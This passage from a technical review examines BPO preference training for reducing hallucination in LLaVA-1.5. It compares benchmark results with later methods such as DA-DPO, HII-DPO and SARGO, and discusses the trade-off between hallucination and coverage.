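The formula for the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for a response by a factor that depends on the reward. If the reference probability is zero, the new probability is zero too, however good the response is. Real language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can be so small that only a very large reward advantage would make up for it. Suppose LLaVA-1.5 gives a long GPT-4V caption a probability of $e^{-200}$ and a typical caption of its own $e^{-60}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, each extra point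 of reward makes a response about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others, so the GPT-4V caption would need a reward 14 points higher to become as likely as LLaVA-1.5's own caption.

Training would nearly stop long before that, because a pair's influence on the model is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's current probability that the chosen response is better. The value of $1-p$ is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 when the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses reaches 2, and less than 0.01 at a gap of 5. Much of that gap can come from the rejected response becoming less likely, as it does in BPO.

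Yang and colleagues checked this on 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily corrected. DPO left the probability of these answers almost unchanged. Their remedy, OPA-DPO, starts with SFT on the corrected answers and the original annotations, which makes both more likely. It then uses the resulting model as the reference for DPO. OPA-DPO also uses the image comparison and the anchor from mDPO.

With 4,800 examples, the full method cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER descriptions that contained a hallucination from 34.7% to 11.6%. The share was 22.6% without the SFT step and 23.2% with only the SFT step. On Object HalBench, the rate fell from 55.7% to 13.0% with the full method and to 23.0% without SFT. The SFT step clearly helps, but it is also extra training on good answers, so its benefit may not come from making those answers on-policy. Preference training without the SFT step still cut the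 AMBER rate by more than a third, which suggests that a model can learn a lot from a pair even if it never learns to write the chosen response.

How far the argument applies to BPO depends on what LLaVA-1.5 had already trained on. Yang and colleagues count an annotated answer as on-policy if the model has already trained on it. According to *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025), LLaVA-1.5's training data included LLaVA-Instruct but neither LLaVAR nor ShareGPT-V, the GPT-4V captions. (The "ShareGPT" that Liu and colleagues list among the sources for LLaVA-1.5 is a collection of text conversations.) By Yang and colleagues' standard, only about 32% of BPO's chosen responses are on-policy. The LLaVAR answers may be more familiar to the model than the captions, because it had trained on other questions about text in images.

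The curve for BPO's chosen responses is flat, as this argument predicts, although an average over all three datasets could hide differences between them. If the argument is right, it is also less likely that BPO works by teaching LLaVA-1.5 to imitate GPT-4V, since the model would hardly learn to write GPT-4V's captions.

Another objection, from Yang and colleagues, is that inserted errors are not the model's own mistakes, so training against them doesn't correct the mistakes it actually makes. When they tested the released POVID model on Object HalBench, 50.7% of its descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 55.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B without the training. But the SymMPO team measured a larger drop on the same benchmark, from 56.5% to 35.9%. The objection also applies to only part of BPO's data, because the model itself generates the responses from noisy images, though not under the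 conditions in which people use it.

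## Did hallucinations fall, and at what cost?

Pi and colleagues trained both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 for two passes over the BPO pairs. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small added matrices, with a rank of 64 and a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁶. Training took about 17 hours for the 7B model and 28 hours for the 13B model on eight A40 GPUs.

The BPO researchers measured hallucination with Object HalBench, using eight prompts. They reported both the share of descriptions that contain a hallucination and the share of all object mentions that are hallucinated. For general ability, they used the 60 tasks of LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet, which separately scores recognition, reading text, knowledge, writing, spatial awareness and maths. GPT-4 was the judge on all three benchmarks.

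| | 7B before | 7B with BPO | 13B before | 13B with BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with a hallucination | 45.9% | 31.9% | 45.2% | 27.3% |
| Hallucinated object mentions | 23.7% | 15.1% | 21.8% | 12.9% |
| MM-Vet | 31.7 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 41.4 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 63.8 | 71.6 | 71.2 | 74.4 |

Everything improved, and the 7B model with BPO caught up with the untrained 13B model on both general tests. The details of MM-Vet are less tidy. The 13B model gained 13.0 points in writing and 11.6 in knowledge, but only 2.5 in reading text and 0.5 in spatial awareness, which depend more directly on the picture. (The 7B model did gain 9.1 points in spatial awareness.)

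On MM-Vet, which has 218 questions (Pi and colleagues write 128), the maths score rose from 7.7 to 11.5 at both model sizes. These scores fit a set of 26 maths questions, so the gain is probably one more correct answer at each size.

### Which parts of the method matter?

To see whether the rejected responses were necessary, Pi and colleagues also ran SFT on the chosen responses alone. The 7B model then scored 33.3 on MM-Vet and the 13B model scored 38.3. Each gained about a third as much as it did with BPO. BPO also beat SFT at every dataset size they tried.

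For the 7B model, though, SFT did nearly as well as BPO in reading text (28.4 against 29.5) and spatial awareness (33.1 against 34.8). The big difference was in recognition, which fell to 35.9 with SFT and rose to 41.3 with BPO.

They then tested whether weakening the image helps. When the 7B model generated its rejected responses from the normal image, training on them gave an MM-Vet score of 32.4. With rejected responses from weakened images, the score was 34.3. The 1.9-point difference equals about four questions and was largest in maths and knowledge. The two versions were within 0.3 points of each other in recognition and spatial awareness, so this is limited evidence that training with weakened images makes a model rely more on the image.

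The full method scored 36.8, so error injection may account for the other 2.5 points, but Pi and colleagues did not test error injection alone. They also did not compare noise levels or repeat any training run, which makes small differences hard to trust.

The most important gap is that these ablations use only MM-Vet. Without a hallucination rate for the SFT models, it is unclear whether training on the same good answers, without rejected responses, would have reduced hallucination.

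### The released model on other tests

In January 2026, researchers at ShanghaiTech University published *DA-DPO*, which includes an outside test of the released 7B weights. They also retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the BPO dataset with ordinary DPO, using one pass instead of two and trying several values of the coefficient $\beta$. The table includes their run with $\beta = 0.2$, twice the value they give for the released model.

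| | Before | Released BPO weights | Retrained, $\beta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination | 54.7% | 43.3% | 44.2% |
| Object HalBench, hallucinated mentions | 15.9% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | 36.4% | 35.7% | 30.0% |
| AMBER, hallucinated mentions | 7.8% | 5.5% | 4.8% |
| AMBER, coverage | 51.0% | 58.4% | 58.5% |
| POPE | 85.8 | 84.3 | 83.8 |
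| GQA | 62.0 | 45.3 | 58.5 |
| SEED-Bench | 66.1 | 57.8 | 47.9 |

The ShanghaiTech team and Pi and colleagues reported different starting scores on Object HalBench, even though both tested the same untrained model. The ShanghaiTech team found a larger share of descriptions with a hallucination (54.7% against 45.9%) but a smaller share of hallucinated mentions (15.9% against 23.7%). The scores probably differ because the teams followed different earlier papers for their prompts and scoring.

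Relative changes are safer to compare. Hallucinated mentions fell by 36% in the original test and 37% in the new one. The share of descriptions with a hallucination fell by 31% in the original test but only 21% in the new one.

The result on AMBER is less favorable, because the share of descriptions containing a hallucination hardly changed. Coverage, the share of annotated objects in a picture that the description mentions, rose from 51.0% to 58.4%. This helps explain the result, since each extra object the model names is another chance for error. If each mention had the same independent chance of error, the AMBER figures would imply about 40% more object mentions per description with BPO. BPO therefore improves the model for users who want thorough descriptions, but makes almost no difference for those who need descriptions with no errors at all.

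The pattern is clearer in the 13B model, which the ShanghaiTech team trained themselves. On AMBER, the share of mentions that were hallucinated fell slightly, from 7.1% to 6.6%, and coverage rose from 52.4% to 61.9%. But the share of descriptions with a hallucination rose from 33.9% to 45.7%. On Object HalBench that share fell from 56.3% to 39.0%, so whether BPO reduces hallucination can depend on the benchmark.

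### The losses on short answers

The released weights' scores fell most on GQA, which tests reasoning about real photographs, and SEED-Bench, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. They dropped nearly 17 points on GQA and 8 on SEED-Bench. The 2024 paper did not include either test.

The losses vary widely with the training settings. The retrained model recovered most of the loss on GQA but did far worse on SEED-Bench. At $\beta = 0.4$, it scored 58.9 on GQA and 55.4 on SEED-Bench.

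A model that had only become worse at recognizing what is in an image would be unlikely to swing like this, and its POPE score would probably have fallen further. Some of the loss may come from the answer format. For example, training on long captions could make a model worse at replying with one word or letter. *DA-DPO* doesn't break down the wrong answers, so this is only a guess.

Training on other preference data lowered general ability less than training on BPO's pairs, but it also reduced hallucination less. After ordinary DPO on 10,000 of the GPT-4V-rated pairs behind Silkie, the model scored 59.8 on GQA and 63.5 on SEED-Bench, and 49.0% of its Object HalBench descriptions contained a hallucination. With the 10,000 human comparisons that Sun and colleagues collected, it scored 60.7 and 64.5, but the hallucination rate was higher, at 58.3%. BPO's dataset is about 18 times as large as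 either, so this comparison is weak evidence about the quality of individual pairs.

### BPO on newer models

The ShanghaiTech team also tried the dataset on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a later and stronger model. The share of descriptions containing a hallucination fell from 41.3% to 34.3% on Object HalBench and from 70.4% to 59.0% on AMBER. However, the share of mentions that were hallucinated on Object HalBench rose from 8.1% to 8.6%, and the LLaVA-Bench score fell from 80.0 to 72.9.

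Coverage also fell, from 74.8% to 66.5%, whereas it had risen with LLaVA-1.5. In a smaller test with 50,000 pairs on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it fell from 68.0% to 62.5%. The four models mentioned between 51% and 75% of the annotated objects before training and between 58% and 67% afterward.

One explanation is that BPO pulls a model towards the level of detail in its chosen responses. That would help a model that gives too little detail and hurt one that already gives more. Four models are too few to settle this, but a developer applying BPO to a current model should probably replace the chosen responses first.

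### Are most of the pairs too easy?

*DA-DPO* attributes BPO's losses to easy pairs, in which the rejected response is obviously worse. In held-out data, the model's preference for the chosen response grew more on easy pairs than on hard ones. Much of the training therefore goes to distinctions the model can already make, and the model learns less about fine details.

The first of the team's two difficulty estimates uses CLIP to score how well each response matches the picture. A large gap between the two scores in a pair marks it as easy. A large version of CLIP gave the chosen response the higher score in 98% of the text-reading pairs and 89% of the caption pairs, but in only 59% of the ordinary question-and-answer pairs. CLIP compares the picture with the response as a whole, without the question. Since it still scored the chosen response higher in nearly all the text-reading pairs, the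 two responses in most of those pairs probably differ by more than a small detail.

The second estimate uses the probabilities LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned to the two responses before preference training. The chosen response scored higher in 85% of the ordinary question-and-answer pairs but only 51% of the caption pairs, which is about chance. The two estimates hardly agree on which pairs are easy.

To test the diagnosis, the team split the pairs into quarters by difficulty and trained a separate model on each with ordinary DPO. Training on the hardest quarter, as estimated by CLIP, lowered the Object HalBench hallucination rate from 54.7% to 41.3%, slightly better than the 43.3% of the released model, which was trained on all the pairs. Training on the easiest quarter lowered it only to 52.7%. A developer could apparently discard most of the dataset without doing much worse on this test.

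Other results fit the diagnosis less well. When the team sorted the pairs by LLaVA-1.5's probabilities instead, the hardest quarter gave 46.7% and the easiest 46.3%. On AMBER, the easiest quarter did better, with hallucinations in 32.4% of descriptions against 35.4% for the hardest. Pairs that are easy by the CLIP estimate do seem nearly useless for Object HalBench, but "easy" isn't a single property that predicts how much a model will learn.

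The second-hardest quarter of pairs by the CLIP estimate reduced hallucinated mentions the most, to 9.7%. The team suggests this is because the hardest quarter may also contain more mislabelled pairs.

### Reweighting the pairs

The team's remedy keeps every pair but gives each its own coefficient. It rescales the two score gaps to between 0 and 1, averages them with roughly equal weights, and adds 1. The result, $\hat{\beta}$, multiplies the usual $\beta$ in the DPO loss. With $\beta = 0.2$, the coefficient ranges from about 0.2 for the hardest pairs to about 0.4 for the easiest.

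A higher coefficient makes a pair's influence on training fade sooner. The loss falls to 0.127 when the two log-ratios differ by 10 if the coefficient is 0.2, but by only 5 if it is 0.4. At the start of training, an easy pair (0.4) influences the model twice as strongly as a hard one (0.2), but its influence becomes the weaker of the two once the difference passes about 4.4.

This reduced the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination to 28.0%, while the GQA score rose to 59.8 and the SEED-Bench score to 64.8. The rate on Object HalBench was 39.7%. The resulting model recovered nearly all the loss on the two general tests and hallucinated less than the released BPO model.

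Part of that improvement was unrelated to difficulty. Ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.2$ reached 30.0% on AMBER and 58.5 on GQA, and reweighting improved these results by only 2 and 1.3 points. Its clear advantages were on SEED-Bench (64.8 against 47.9) and Object HalBench (39.7% against 44.2%), but the SEED-Bench score dropped to 58.4 when reweighting was used with $\beta = 0.3$.

### LLaVA-1.5 in 2026

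Researchers still use LLaVA-1.5 to compare training methods, and the best results are now far ahead of BPO's. In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built training data from pictures that provoke hallucinations. They used an object detector to find an object in a photograph, such as a sink in a bathroom, and masked it until the detector could no longer find it. They asked the model for ten descriptions of the masked picture and kept the picture if at least five still mentioned the missing object.

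They made pairs of sentences from these pictures, one accurate and one mentioning an object that isn't there. The model being trained wrote both sentences as continuations of the same opening text. The table compares the results for the 7B model with those of BPO and two other methods from 2026: OPPO, from *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, and C²-DPO, which Ko and colleagues designed to make models use a caption supplied with the picture.

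| Method (source of scores) | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination | Relative fall | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPO (Pi and colleagues) | 45.9% → 31.9% | 31% | not reported |
| BPO (*DA-DPO*) | 54.7% → 43.3% | 21% | 36.4% → 35.7% |
| DA-DPO (*DA-DPO*) | 54.7% → 39.7% | 27% | 36.4% → 28.0% |
| OPPO (*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*) | 54.7% → 28.9% | 47% | 40.4% → 14.9% |
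| C²-DPO (Ko and colleagues) | 52.7% → 4.8% | 91% | 35.5% → 13.8% |
| HII-DPO (Yang, Guo and colleagues) | 52.7% → 4.0% | 92% | 35.5% → 13.5% |

The set-ups differ, and none of the last three papers includes BPO in its comparison. Still, the gap between 31% and 92% is too large for differences in prompts and scoring to explain.

The ablations by Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest what explains some of the gap between their hallucination rate and BPO's. Their rate rose from 4.0% to 12.5% when they used pairs of whole responses, as BPO does, and to 9.3% when they masked random objects without checking which ones the model would hallucinate. Precise pairs aimed at the model's own mistakes help a lot, but even the weaker versions did far better than BPO. All the versions used the model's own sentences, checked by a detector, for both sides of the pair.

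Their method also did not cause large losses elsewhere. Accuracy on TextVQA, a test of reading text in pictures, stayed at 58.2%, and MM-Vet rose from 31.0 to 33.8. The drop on GQA in the released BPO model is evidently not an unavoidable result of preference training.

However, a model that hallucinates less can also leave out more of what is in the picture. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less*, Lee (2026) examined four public preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that all four name fewer of the objects in a picture. In RLAIF-V, the best of them, hallucinated mentions fell from 14.4% to 3.4%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 80.5% to 68.4%.

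Lee then made the original model end its answers earlier by adding a constant to the score of the end-of-answer token. Without any training, this reproduced 58% to 86% of the fall in hallucinated mentions for three of the four versions. RLAIF-V was still better than the original model with shortened answers when both named the same share of objects, but by 4 to 5 points instead of 11.

BPO was not among the four, but it raised AMBER coverage on LLaVA-1.5, so its reduction in hallucinated mentions there can't come from saying less. OPPO also raised coverage, from 50.1% to 59.3%, and cut hallucination much more than BPO did. The papers on HII-DPO and C²-DPO don't report coverage, so their very low hallucination rates may be partly due to the effect that Lee found. In another comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, *Beyond Seeing* (2026) reports that every preference-trained version hallucinated less than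 the original model, but that AMBER coverage fell and the original kept the best POPE score.

The trade-off persists in newer models. *SARGO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-4B hallucinates in 60.8% of its AMBER descriptions and covers 74.2% of the objects. Training with SymMPO reduced these figures to 36.5% and 66.9%. SARGO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards coverage as well as accuracy, had a hallucination rate of 36.7% and coverage of 76.2%. Without the part of the reward that discourages very short or repetitive answers, SARGO's hallucination rate fell to 6.8%, but coverage dropped to 58.0% and the answers became extremely short.
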